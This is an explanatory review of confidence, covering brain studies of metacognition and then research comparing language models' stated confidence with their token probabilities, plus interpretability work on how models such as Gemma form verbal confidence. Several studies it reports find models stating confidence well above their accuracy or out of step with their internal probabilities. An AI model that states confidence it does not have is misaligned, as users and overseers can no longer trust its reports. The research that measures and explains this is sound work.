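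Most of the studies behind these clusters looked for activity that changed with a person's confidence, and the analysis pooled increases and decreases. A cluster may therefore reflect confidence in one study and doubt in another. A region's activity can also track confidence without helping people tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Only 11 of the studies looked at how well people's confidence separated the two, and the results were inconclusive. Vaccaro and Fleming attribute this to the small number of studies, since a meta-analysis of this kind usually needs 17 to 20.

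They also found that two parts of the prefrontal cortex are involved both in judging one's own performance and in thinking about what other people think. This overlap would make sense if people judge their own choices the way Anna judged Ben's, but it is only suggestive, because one region can take part in very different computations.

### Changing confidence without changing accuracy

A region can be active during confidence judgments without contributing to them, so researchers have to interfere with it to find out whether it contributes. Cortese et al. (2016), in *Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance*, explain that if the same neural circuits process the evidence and compute confidence, anything that changes confidence should change accuracy too. If confidence arises at a later stage, it should be possible to change confidence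 without changing accuracy.

Interfering early in the process does seem to affect both choices and confidence. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, researchers used light to suppress neurons in a visual area while two monkeys did the moving-dots task with a sure-reward option. The suppression biased both, but only temporarily.

The result was different in the pulvinar, a structure deep in the brain with connections to many visual areas. In *Responses of pulvinar neurons reflect a subject's confidence in visual categorization* (2013), Komura, Nikkuni and colleagues gave monkeys a visual task they could opt out of. According to the review *Cerebral hierarchies*, about 30% of the pulvinar neurons fired more when the monkeys acted as though they were certain. When these neurons fired less, the monkeys were more likely to opt out, even if the display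 was equally clear. When Komura and colleagues silenced the pulvinar, the monkeys opted out more often but categorised what they saw just as well as before.

The monkeys opted out more often only when the target appeared on the side of the visual field opposite the silenced pulvinar. If the silencing had made them more cautious in general, they would have opted out more often wherever the target appeared. The difference between the two sides makes it more likely that they had lost confidence in what they saw on the affected side.

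In *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation over the Orbitofrontal Cortex Enhances Self-Reported Confidence*, Saccenti, Moro and colleagues (2025) tested whether stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex changes the accuracy of people's decisions, or how well their confidence tracks that accuracy. Twenty volunteers judged which of two boxes contained more dots and rated their confidence, 240 times in each of two sessions at least a week apart. In one session, electrodes on the forehead delivered a weak current for 20 minutes. In the other, the current came on only briefly at the beginning and end, so that the sessions would feel the same. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew which session was which. With the 20-minute current, average confidence was about 6% higher, but accuracy was essentially the same (70% compared with 69%).

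The current also made people's confidence less informative. Meta-d′, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, fell from 0.93 to 0.72. This is not strong evidence. If the current had no effect, a difference at least that large would turn up almost 5% of the time, and Saccenti and colleagues warn that 20 people are too few for much statistical power. It is also hard to confine a current applied at the forehead to one brain region.

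Cortese and colleagues used a gentler method, decoded neurofeedback. Researchers first train a computer program to recognize which patterns of brain activity go with high or low confidence. People then lie in a scanner and receive a better score whenever their brain activity comes closer to the pattern the researchers chose, and over time they learn to produce it. *Neurofeedback*, a 2024 paper on how people might abuse the technique, reports that the training made people more or less confident, depending on the pattern, without affecting how well they did the task.

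Each of these methods has weaknesses, but their results agree. Fleming (2023), in *Metacognition and Confidence*, adds that damage to an area near the front of the prefrontal cortex, or temporary disruption of it, can also change confidence without changing performance, in both humans and monkeys. This is compatible with Kiani and Shadlen's findings, because the neurons that weigh the evidence may well carry all the information that confidence requires. Other parts of the brain still have to turn that information into a rating or a decision to opt out, and they can do so badly.

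### Ecstatic epilepsy

The changes in these experiments, including Saccenti's, are small. By contrast, some people with epilepsy feel, for a few moments at a time, something like having understood the universe.

In focal epilepsy, a seizure begins in one part of the brain and may then spread. Only the patient notices the first stage, called the aura. Picard, Bossaerts and Bartolomei (2021), in *Epilepsy and Ecstatic Experiences*, review a rare form in which the aura is a state of bliss and clarity. Dostoevsky had such seizures and gave them to Prince Myshkin in *The Idiot*. The medical literature contains only about 50 cases, mostly in reports on single patients. Many more probably go unreported because patients struggle to describe the experience and fear being thought mad.

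Doctors identified about 20 cases in ten years by interviewing patients at hospitals in Geneva and Marseille. All these patients described a sensation of mental clarity, which some called revelation, knowledge or certainty. They also felt more aware of themselves, and nearly all were intensely happy, though some feared that convulsions would follow. Picard and colleagues compare this to the mystical experiences that William James studied. James thought these experiences gave people insight into deep truths that ordinary reasoning could not reach.

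In two patients, scans during a seizure showed increased blood flow in or near the anterior insula, the front part of the region where Vaccaro and Fleming also found clusters. The best evidence about where the experience comes from is a recording from a woman in Marseille whose epilepsy did not respond to drugs. Before surgery, doctors placed electrodes inside her brain to find the source of her seizures. They recorded one that began in the temporal lobe and reached the dorsal (upper) anterior insula in less than a second, and her ecstatic feelings began as it arrived.

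The doctors also brought on her ecstatic aura by electrically stimulating the dorsal anterior insula for three seconds, and it returned when they repeated the stimulation. Stimulating the part of the temporal lobe where the seizure had begun did not produce the aura. The insula stimulation did not set off any continuing abnormal activity, so a hidden seizure elsewhere is an unlikely explanation. Doctors later produced ecstatic auras in two more patients in the same way, stimulating the left side of the brain in one and the right side in the other.

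Three patients is a very small sample, and all of them already had ecstatic epilepsy. Picard and colleagues acknowledge that years of seizures might have changed these patients' brains so that stimulating the insula had an effect it would not have in other people. They mention a patient with a different kind of epilepsy in whom stimulation also produced an ecstatic experience, but they had not yet published that case. They also cannot say why seizures or stimulation in the same place have this effect on only some people.

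Picard and colleagues base their theory of why the insula might produce certainty on the idea that the brain is always predicting the signals it will receive from the body and the outside world. A signal that does not match the prediction registers as surprise, and the person has to learn or act in response. Imaging studies have linked the dorsal anterior insula to surprise and uncertainty in many kinds of task. During a seizure or electrical stimulation, large numbers of neurons fire in synchrony. Picard and colleagues suggest that this leaves the insula unable to register any mismatch, so the world seems exactly as predicted and the patient feels that they understand it completely.

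This is still a hypothesis. The scans and the stimulation show where the experience arises, but they do not measure whether surprise disappears during it. A lack of surprise also might not feel like a revelation, since a quiet evening at home involves little surprise and does not feel like one. Having no surprise at all may be very different from having a little, but someone would need to test that.

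These patients are the best evidence for Burton's claim that certainty comes from brain processes that work independently of reason. A few seconds of electric current contain no information about the world but can make a person feel that everything is clear, so certainty can arise without evidence. This does not show that it usually does, just as seeing flashes of light when you press on a closed eye does not show that vision is independent of light. Without such interference, people, monkeys and rats are more confident when they have better evidence. The patients' certainty also seems unusual. Picard and colleagues describe a general sense of understanding, and do not report that anyone became surer of a particular fact, such as where Yale is.

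### Private and public confidence

The human experiments above mostly rely on people to say how confident they feel, but people often have reasons to express more or less confidence than they have. A politician may defend a policy she privately doubts, and an employee who is sure his manager is wrong may say so only tentatively. Bang, Ershadmanesh and colleagues (2020), in *Private–public mappings in human prefrontal cortex*, recreated this situation in an experiment with moving dots.

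Twenty-eight people judged which way dots were moving and then reported their confidence on a scale from 1 to 6. On each trial they had one of four partners, and whichever of the two reported more confidence decided the answer for both. The partners were really computer simulations, all as accurate as the participant, but some usually reported high confidence and others low.

To get as many answers right as possible, participants had to match their partner's average confidence. If one partner always reported more confidence, that person would always decide the answer, and the pair would be wrong whenever only the other partner was right. Participants reported more confidence when more of the dots moved together, but also, as matching requires, when their partner was more confident.

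Brain scans suggested that different parts of the prefrontal cortex are involved in feeling confident and in deciding what to report. Activity in the perigenual anterior cingulate cortex followed the strength of the motion but showed no clear relation to the partner. Activity in the lateral frontal pole also rose with the strength of the motion, but it was higher too when the partner was especially confident or unconfident, which is when participants had to adjust their reports the most. Bang and colleagues conclude that the lateral frontal pole helps convert a private sense of confidence into a public report.

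Nobody can observe private confidence directly, so the researchers estimated it. They used each person's earlier reports to work out how the dots, the time taken to answer and the partner affected reported confidence, then calculated what the person would have reported if the partner had made no difference. That estimate depends on their statistical model, but the reports themselves show that the same person, seeing equally clear dots, gave different numbers to different partners. This happened even though the partner's identity appeared only after the person had made their choice, and gave no information about the dots.

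A person's confidence rating can therefore mislead in two ways. The feeling behind it may not match the evidence, as when electrical stimulation of the insula makes everything seem clear. The rating may also not match the feeling, as when a participant says 5 to a bold partner but would have said 3 to a timid one. Someone who hears only the rating cannot tell which mismatch is responsible when it turns out to be wrong.

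## How far does a model's stated confidence depart from its internal probabilities?

Bang and colleagues could only estimate what their volunteers privately thought, but researchers who can run a language model themselves can record both the confidence it states and the probability it assigned to its answer. Comparing the two is difficult because they can agree in one respect and disagree in another, and because the same answer can have very different probabilities depending on the text before it.

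### Findings from 2022 to 2024

The first results were encouraging. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters, nearly all of them base models. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models gave well-calibrated probabilities to the letters. For open questions, the researchers had a model write an answer, then asked it whether that answer was true or false. The probability of the token "True" helped to tell right answers from wrong ones, and helped more when the model was also shown several of its other attempts.

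Kadavath and colleagues also looked briefly at models after RLHF. The models' probabilities seemed poorly calibrated at first, but a simple adjustment called temperature scaling largely fixed this on several tests. Temperature scaling divides all the scores by the same number before softmax turns them into probabilities. In the earlier example about the capital of Australia, dividing by 2 would lower the probability of "Canberra" from 84% to 63%. These experiments show that a model's probabilities can contain good information about its accuracy. They don't show that its statements reflect that information, because none of them had a model write down how confident it was.

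Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asked ChatGPT and four other chat models trained with RLHF to state their confidence as numbers. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, ChatGPT's stated confidence had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.068, about half the 0.140 of what the paper calls its conditional probabilities. The researchers estimated these by asking each question ten times and taking the share of attempts that gave the most common answer, rather than from token probabilities, which many commercial models did not reveal. Stated confidence was therefore better calibrated than the consistency of ChatGPT's answers, but it was hardly any better at ranking them. On a measure of how accurate ChatGPT would be if it answered only the questions it was surest about, stated confidence scored 0.879 and consistency 0.869. Both were badly calibrated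 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, with ECEs of 0.389 for stated confidence and 0.451 for consistency.

Stated confidence can be more accurate than a poor alternative and still be much too high. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested five models, including GPT-4, and found that the models mostly stated confidence levels between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of 5. At each level of stated confidence, the models answered school maths problems correctly much less often than they claimed.

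People using a chatbot seldom ask for a percentage, so the wording of the answer matters as well. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, measured faithful calibration, which is whether a model sounds as sure as its own repeated answers justify. For a response that makes a single claim,

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|.

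Decisiveness is how likely a claim seems to a reader judging only by its wording. The researchers had another language model estimate it. Confidence is the share of 20 further answers that do not contradict the claim. Suppose a model generates the unhedged claim that someone was born in 1961, which has a decisiveness of 1, but 12 of the 20 further answers give another year. The claim's confidence and faithfulness are both 0.4.

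Yona and colleagues then averaged faithfulness so that every level of confidence counted equally. A model that always sounds certain scores 0.5 on this measure, however often it contradicts itself. With an ordinary prompt, five Gemini and GPT models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 because they never hedged. When the prompt told them to hedge if they were uncertain, the best score rose to 0.70, but most scores stayed below 0.6. The models hedged on some answers that they gave consistently and still sounded certain about others that they gave inconsistently.

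In *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) had four models add "certain" or "uncertain" to each answer, and compared this with the answer's token probability. The two were only weakly related on single questions, with rank correlations between 0.13 and 0.38 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The correlation usually rose above 0.7 when the researchers sorted the answers by token probability and averaged them in ten groups, which makes the relationship look much stronger than it is for individual answers.

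Ni and colleagues concluded that token probability was a better guide than stated confidence to whether an answer was right, provided that someone first uses similar questions to choose a cut-off between "certain" and "uncertain". With such a cut-off, Llama 2's token probabilities gave the right label to 73% of its answers, compared with 45% for its stated confidence. This is only slightly better than labelling every answer "uncertain", which would have been right 70% of the time because Llama 2 answered only 30% of the questions correctly. The result for ChatGPT is more convincing, at 67% for token probabilities, compared with 53% for stated confidence and 58% for labelling every answer "uncertain".

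### Thirty models on ten tasks

The broadest comparison so far, an August 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues, tested 30 models on ten tasks. The models come from Meta's Llama, Mistral AI's Mistral and Alibaba's Qwen families and include both base and instruction-tuned versions. In eight tasks the models chose from fixed options, such as whether a sentence was grammatical or whether two questions meant the same thing. In the other two they wrote their own answers.

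For the eight tasks with fixed options, the researchers used three measures. Correlation measures whether stated confidence and token probability rise and fall together across questions. Distance measures how far apart they are once both are on a scale from 0 to 1. The third measure is the ECE of stated confidence, which doesn't depend on token probability. A model that always stated 0.2 more than its token probability would have a perfect correlation but a considerable distance. If a model stated 0.9 every time while its token probabilities varied between 0.85 and 0.95, the distance would be tiny and there would be no correlation.

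On single questions, the correlation between a model's stated confidence and its token probability averaged 0.135, which means that stated confidence accounts for less than 2% of the variation in token probability. But the correlation varied widely. With one prompt, the correlation for the base model Qwen2.5-14B was 0.82 on a task about unusual combinations of concepts and −0.09 on a task about cause and effect.

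Zhang and colleagues also averaged stated confidence and token probability for each combination of model, task and prompt, and then correlated those averages. The correlation was 0.26 for base models and almost exactly zero (−0.005) for instruction-tuned ones. The near-zero figure means only that instruction-tuned models with higher token probabilities on a whole task did not state higher confidence on that task. It does not show that instruction tuning removes the relationship between a model's stated confidence and its internal probabilities. On single questions, the correlation averaged 0.172 for instruction-tuned models and 0.118 for base models, a difference that could be due to chance.

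Instruction-tuned models stated their confidence less accurately than base models, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.287 compared with 0.191. The prompts may explain some of that difference. Prompts for base models included two worked examples with middling confidence scores, such as 5 and 6, which may have kept those models' scores down. Prompts for instruction-tuned models instead gave instructions about the format, with a single example score of 2.

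Their token probabilities were no better calibrated. The researchers measured this while checking whether asking for a confidence score disturbed those probabilities. The expected calibration error was 0.286 for instruction-tuned models, practically the same as for their stated confidence, and between 0.12 and 0.14 for base models. Instruction-tuned models gave their chosen option an average probability of about 0.88, compared with about 0.6 for base models, but were no more accurate. Both their stated confidence and their token probabilities were overconfident, so they were not misreporting well-calibrated probabilities. Tian and colleagues suggest a possible reason, which is that preference training concentrates probability on the answers people like best.

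Stated confidence and token probability can correlate strongly without either being accurate. In the Ruin Names task, the model must pick the humorous edit of a well-known name, such as "the polling stones" for the Rolling Stones. Its accuracy was fairly low, but the two measures agreed unusually well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that both may have reflected how familiar the spelling looked.

When models wrote their own answers, the researchers compared stated confidence with semantic entropy, the spread of meanings across five attempts. On TriviaQA, higher confidence went with less spread for all ten instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models they report, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.59. On questions about a passage of text, most correlations were below 0.1.

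Stated confidence also changed for reasons unrelated to the question. For three of the models, the researchers added a short remark before the task that criticised the model's earlier answers, praised them, or was irrelevant, such as a sentence about discussing philosophy with a toaster. All three types of remark raised the average confidence score, from 8.4 out of 10 to between 8.6 and 8.8, and weakened its correlation with token probability. Telling the models to make their scores reflect their final-layer probabilities made no significant difference.

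### Scores bunched near the top

Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the weak correlation to the models using few different scores. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) give an extreme example in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*. On one dataset, Qwen3-32B stated only eight different confidence levels and gave 95% for more than half of its answers.

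Suppose six answers have token probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.65 and 0.50. They form 15 pairs, and the probabilities differ in every pair. If the model states 95% confidence in the first five answers and 90% in the last, its stated confidence differs only in the five pairs that include the last answer, so a reader can't tell from it which answer was more probable in the other ten.

Overconfidence does less damage when the model still states higher confidence for answers that are more likely to be right. If the model had stated 99%, 97%, 95%, 93%, 91% and 89%, someone with a record of its past performance might learn that "91%" usually means about 65%, and correct for it. This kind of correction cannot distinguish between five answers that are all given 95%.

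Token probabilities can also cluster. In larger instruction-tuned models they are often close to 1, so they vary little with stated confidence. This may be why the correlation between the two tends to rise with size among base models but not among instruction-tuned ones.

In Zhang and colleagues' data, models with more varied confidence scores tended to have a higher correlation between stated confidence and internal probabilities, but also a larger distance between them, since scores can vary a lot and still be far too high. These are patterns across models and tasks, so they do not show what would happen if someone made a particular model use more of the scale.

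Varied scores can still be useful. In a small experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, the researchers collected 16 answers to each question and combined them by voting. A simple majority vote was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting each answer by its stated confidence, from 0 to 10, raised accuracy to 78.3%. With only three levels of confidence ("very confident", "moderately confident" and "uncertain"), accuracy was 75.3%. Weighting can help as long as right answers tend to get somewhat higher scores than wrong ones, even if the scores shouldn't be read as probabilities.

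Some of the lost detail may also be recoverable from the model itself. When a model writes "95%", it has usually given some probability to other numbers too. Suppose it gave 60% to "95", 30% to "90" and 10% to "80". The weighted average is 92, while another answer also given "95%" might average 94. Merdjanovska and colleagues used the probabilities of the digits in a similar way, and this ranked answers better than any other method they tried. The method requires access to those probabilities.

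The researchers also found that bunching can distort comparisons between confidence signals. In a common test, researchers discard the least confident answers step by step and plot the accuracy of those that remain. When many answers have the same confidence, the plot has only a few points, and researchers have to decide how to join them. Consistency ranked as the best signal when the points were joined one way and the worst when they were joined another way.

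### One answer, two probabilities

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found a more basic problem with comparing stated confidence and token probability. They asked five instruction-tuned models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, for their best guess and the probability that it was correct. They then measured the answer's token probability, changing only the text before the answer and keeping the answer, the stated confidence and the correctness verdict fixed.

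A model can compute the probability of any words after any text, whether or not it would have written them there. Kim and Kang computed the probability of answers after different texts, including the original prompt, which asked for a guess as short as possible, and the bare question. They used the geometric mean of the token probabilities so that long answers would not score lower just for being long. For two tokens, this is the square root of their product.

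Suppose a model answers "Canberra" and states 90%, and that "Canberra" consists of the tokens "Can" and "berra". After the original prompt, their probabilities might be 0.6 and 0.9, which gives

√(0.6 × 0.9) ≈ 0.73.

After the bare question, the model might be much more likely to begin a full sentence, such as "The capital of Australia is Canberra". The probability that its reply starts with "Can" might then be only 0.025, even though "berra" is as likely as before to come next:

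√(0.025 × 0.9) = 0.15.

The stated 90% is 17 percentage points above the first figure, 0.73, and 75 points above the second, 0.15. The token probabilities in this example are invented, but these two figures are the averages that Kim and Kang found across the 20 combinations of five models and four question sets.

The choice of text also changed which signal looked better. Stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702, while token probability scored 0.568 after the bare question and 0.757 after the original prompt. The better signal clearly changed in 8 of the 20 combinations and seemed to change in 5 more. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so changing the text must have reordered the answers, not just made them all less likely.

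Token probabilities were mostly too low after the bare question, but after the original prompt they were too high in all 20 combinations. ECE does not distinguish between these two kinds of error, and its average was nearly the same in both cases, at 0.309 after the bare question and 0.308 after the original prompt. Stated confidence was worse calibrated than either, with an ECE of 0.433.

Most of the change came from the instruction to give only a short guess. Adding such an instruction to the question, without mentioning confidence, raised the average token probability from 0.185 to 0.562 and its AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722. Also asking for a probability hardly affected the ranking. We would expect this if token probability after a bare question depended largely on how the model would phrase its reply, as in the Canberra example.

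Grading also affects the comparison. When Kim and Kang counted only exact matches as correct, accuracy on three of the question sets fell from 49% to 39%. This made token probability after the bare question look better relative to stated confidence, but only because the token probability was already low.

Kim and Kang say that no choice of text is neutral. If a model's confidence will determine whether it gives an answer, they recommend measuring token probability after the prompt that produced the answer. On average, token probability measured this way ranks answers better than stated confidence does, which agrees with Ni and colleagues' conclusion. Tian and colleagues' result doesn't contradict this, since they compared stated confidence with consistency. But a figure for how far a model overstates its internal confidence means little without the prompt used to measure it.

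This problem probably affects Zhang and colleagues' correlation of 0.135 less, because they used fixed options for those tasks. When Kim and Kang gave their models lettered options, changing the text had little effect on four of the five models and never changed which signal had the better AUROC. Zhang and colleagues also found that leaving out the request for a confidence score did not significantly change the token probabilities of their instruction-tuned models.

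Stated confidence has its own measurement problems. Kim and Kang sometimes replaced the model's answer with another and had the model state a probability for the replacement. On TriviaQA, which accepts several versions of each answer, the model gave the standard version 11 percentage points more confidence than the first listed alternative, although both were correct. Across all four question sets, it gave a correct answer only 6 points more than a plausible wrong one.

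### The most capable models

Nearly all of Zhang and colleagues' models have between 3 and 14 billion parameters. Kim and Kang repeated their main test on models with up to 72 billion, and changing the text made at least as much difference in the larger models. All these models are open-weight, and none is among the most capable systems of 2026. Outside researchers cannot make the same comparison for a commercial model that does not return token probabilities.

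Researchers can still compare the confidence such a model states with how consistently it answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7 on Yona and colleagues' measure of faithfulness, where a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5. The best result in 2024 was already 0.70. Consistent with this, Sánchez found that flagship models state the same confidence when they are wrong as when they are right.

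Another approach is to count how often a model declines to answer instead of giving a wrong answer. Suppose one model gets 70 out of 100 questions right, gets 25 wrong and declines 5, while another gets 50 right, gets 15 wrong and declines 35. The first model gets more questions right, but it gives a wrong answer to 25 of the 30 it doesn't get right, compared with 15 of 50 for the second.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026 and since replaced by newer versions, resembled the first model. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the AI education site DeepLearning.AI, it beat every other model tested on the factual recall part of a benchmark called AA-Omniscience. It came only 15th on the part that measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it could have declined or admitted ignorance. The ranking doesn't show whether Fable 5's internal probabilities were also high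 when it was wrong, or were low and it answered anyway.

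## How does a model produce the confidence it states?

Models learn to turn an answer into "95%" during training rather than by following a programmed rule, so researchers have to find the computation by recording a model's activations and changing them. Each layer computes a new list of activations for each token, so a list is identified by its token position and layer. Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, has 62 layers, so a 200-token prompt gives researchers 12,400 lists to examine.

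A model's layers use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier tokens but never later ones, so the activations for a word can't depend on the text after it. Researchers can therefore use activations from before a request for an assessment to test whether the model has already begun to assess its answer.

### Before or after the request

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) compares two hypotheses. The first is that the model computes its confidence only when prompted for it, by going back to the question and the answer. The second is that the model forms an assessment as it answers, stores it, and retrieves it when asked.

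The researchers first had Gemma answer trivia questions. They then showed it each question with its own answer, followed by a line break and a request to choose one of ten confidence ratings from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with a colon, where the model generates its rating. The activations at the line-break token can depend on the question and the answer but not on the request, because the request comes later. If these activations carry a confidence signal that affects the rating, the model must have formed that signal before the request.

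The researchers used steering to look for such a signal. They took the average activations for 25 answers that Gemma rated "Almost certain" and subtracted the average for 25 that it rated "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the difference should reflect confidence rather than correctness. Adding this difference at the line break in new trials raised Gemma's ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the colon also worked, but only in later layers, around 30 to 35. Steering at the token just after the line break had no effect.

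Patching tests whether a state is enough to produce an effect. The researchers removed the answer by replacing its tokens with averages from other trials, and the ratings fell to the lowest class. They then restored the original activations at the line break in one layer and nothing else. In layer 25 this recovered 24% of the lost confidence, while doing the same one token later recovered none. Restoring the colon in late layers recovered nearly all of it, as expected, because the model generates the rating directly from there.

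Noising, the reverse test, checks whether the model needs a state. The researchers replaced the line break's activations with an average over confident and unconfident trials, which only partly disrupted the ratings.

These results don't rule out that the line break merely holds a copy of the answer, which later layers then judge. To test this, the researchers took a question that Gemma had answered with high stated confidence and replaced the line break's activations with those from a low-confidence question. Gemma's stated confidence dropped, even though the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. Activations from another high-confidence question did not have this effect. The swap therefore transferred a level of confidence, not just the content of another answer.

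Finally, attention blocking, which prevents one token from drawing on another, helps trace the signal's route. Blocking the colon's access to the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking its access to an irrelevant token did. This is the main evidence against the first hypothesis. Blocking the colon's access to the line break also made no difference at first, probably because the signal could travel through the more than one hundred tokens between them, which came from the long list of ratings. With a much shorter prompt that asked only for a digit from 0 to 9, the same block changed up to 21% of ratings. Blocking the line break's access to the answer changed about 20%, and did so in earlier layers. This order suggests that the signal passes from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

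Tokens other than the line break must also draw information from the answer. In the long prompt, blocking all later tokens from accessing the answer changed 70% of ratings, and 40% still changed when only the line break kept its access. Some of these other tokens come after the request, so Kumaran and colleagues call stored confidence the dominant mechanism but not the only one.

They found much the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B, in maths and multiple-choice questions, and in Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model from Mistral AI. In Magistral, patching and swapping at the line break worked, but noising it had no effect, probably because the written reasoning before the answer also carried information about confidence, so the model didn't need the line break.

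### What the stored state contains

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the stored state is a richer assessment of how well the answer fits the question than the answer's probability alone. They took six measures of the answer's token probabilities, including the average, the lowest, and the values for the first and last tokens. Together these explained only 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings. The activations at the line break explained a further 38%.

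Token probabilities leave 90% of the variation in Gemma's ratings unexplained, but not all of that necessarily reflects an assessment of the answer. Gemma had also rated the same answers to the same questions in the first round, under a prompt that began with the instructions about confidence. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.63, so they shared only about 40% of their variation. Even if the ratings carry more information than token probabilities, they separated right answers from wrong ones slightly less well, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75 for the average token probability. Some of what they add could reflect how familiar the topic is.

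*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, a follow-up by Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), gives better support for the idea of an assessment. The researchers showed Gemma its own answers and asked whether each was correct. It accepted 98% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones. They then tried to predict which wrong answers it would reject. Token probability did no better than chance (AUROC 0.48), while the confidence Gemma had stated earlier reached 0.74. A probe on the line break's activations reached 0.96, even though the line break came before the question about correctness. The stored state therefore contained information that was missing from the stated confidence. This fits Fleming and Daw's second-order model, in which the computation that evaluates a choice is partly separate from the one that made it.

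But the 0.96 is for predicting Gemma's own verdict, which missed two-thirds of its mistakes. Using the same activations to predict which of Gemma's changed answers would be right gave an AUROC of 0.61, which is only a little better than chance or any of the outward signals.

If a model assesses its answer, its confidence ought to change when the answer does. Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) found in *ADVICE* that the confidence of two smaller models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, hardly changed. They collected up to 30 answers to each question from each model and compared the probabilities it gave to each possible confidence score after different answers. For most pairs of answers, these probabilities were nearly identical. Some of those pairs may have been the same answer in different words, but this can't fully explain the result, since Kim and Kang also found that their models stated only slightly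 more confidence in correct answers than in plausible wrong ones.

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied two models with 3 billion parameters. They looked for cases in which a model was confidently wrong and became less confident when they replaced its answer with the correct one. For example, when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, one model answered "architect", but he was a politician. The researchers replaced "architect" with "politician", then "priest", then "board game", and made similar substitutions for other questions. On average, the correct, incorrect and absurd substitutes all lowered the model's preference for high confidence scores by about the same amount. Because the researchers had selected cases where the correct answer lowered confidence, this result does not describe how the models treat answers in general. But it does show that a model's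 confidence can depend on the answer without depending on whether the answer is correct.

Gemma 3 27B seems to do better than this. In the follow-up by Kumaran and colleagues, it also had to check wrong answers that the researchers had planted. It was better at telling these from right answers than at spotting its own mistakes, and better still when the planted answer was far-fetched. Larger models may therefore do more to assess an answer, but the tests differed enough that this is only a guess.

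### Two directions

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied how the information behind a model's stated confidence relates to the information about its accuracy. They worked with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The figures below come from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B.

The researchers measured accuracy by having the model answer each question 50 times and counting how often it was right. They then trained a probe to predict this share from the activations at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. The probe's weights define a direction, and the further a question's activations lie in that direction, the higher the predicted accuracy. The predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with measured accuracy after the researchers sorted measured accuracy into bins. On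 new questions, the probe explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy.

In a separate prompt, they asked the model to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it could solve the problem, without solving it. A second probe's predictions explained up to 85% of the variation in these ratings. The two probes used almost unrelated directions. The cosine between them, which measures how closely they line up, was below 0.04 in every layer.

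Suppose, to make this concrete, that each question's activations consisted of only two numbers, so that we could plot the questions as points on a map. Accuracy rises towards the east, the direction (1, 0), and stated confidence rises towards the north, (0, 1). The cosine of two directions is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the product of their lengths:

cosine = (1 × 0 + 0 × 1) / (1 × 1) = 0.

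Directions with a cosine of zero are orthogonal, or at right angles. If stated confidence rises to the north and predicted accuracy rises to the east, moving a point north raises stated confidence without changing predicted accuracy. If confidence instead rose to the north-east, (1, 1), its cosine with east would be 1/√2, or about 0.71, and moving a point east would raise both. A cosine of −1 would mean that the two directions were opposite.

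Stated confidence can still be related to accuracy when their directions are orthogonal. Suppose accuracy increases to the east and confidence increases to the north. If all the questions lay along a road running north-east, accuracy and confidence would rise together. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two directions picked at random are nearly always close to orthogonal. A cosine of 0.04 therefore suggests that the directions are unrelated, rather than that something makes them orthogonal.

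Miao and Ungar took some of this into account. They found ten directions for accuracy and ten for stated confidence. When they removed the accuracy directions from the activations, a probe for stated confidence kept 96–99% of its predictive power. They also looked for the combinations of directions from each set that correlated most strongly across actual questions. In most layers these were only weakly correlated, at between 0.23 and 0.36.

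They also checked whether the confidence direction affects what the model says. On maths problems, Mistral 7B stated an average confidence of 65%. Steering it one way lowered this to 23%, and steering it the other way raised it to 99%. However, they had built the steering direction by prompting the models in eleven ways, some of which told the model what to say. One prompt told it to assume that it was probably wrong and to give most problems a score below 20. Comparing high and low ratings of the same question controls for its difficulty, but not for the different instructions. The direction may therefore partly reflect an instruction to sound cautious rather than an assessment of the problem.

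### Solving and rating together

Miao and Ungar report that the relationship between the confidence and accuracy directions gets worse when the model has to solve a problem and rate its confidence in the same response. They calculated the directions more simply this time, by subtracting average activations for low-confidence cases from those for high-confidence cases, and did the same with incorrect and correct answers. When the model only had to rate its confidence, the cosine between the directions rose to +0.26 in layer 21, an angle of about 75°, so the directions were slightly aligned. When it also had to solve the problem, the cosine was negative in every layer and reached −0.63 in layer 15, an angle of about 129°. Activations typical of high stated confidence then resembled those typical of problems the model gets wrong. Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect"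 and suggest that the model's confidence rises with the effort a problem takes.

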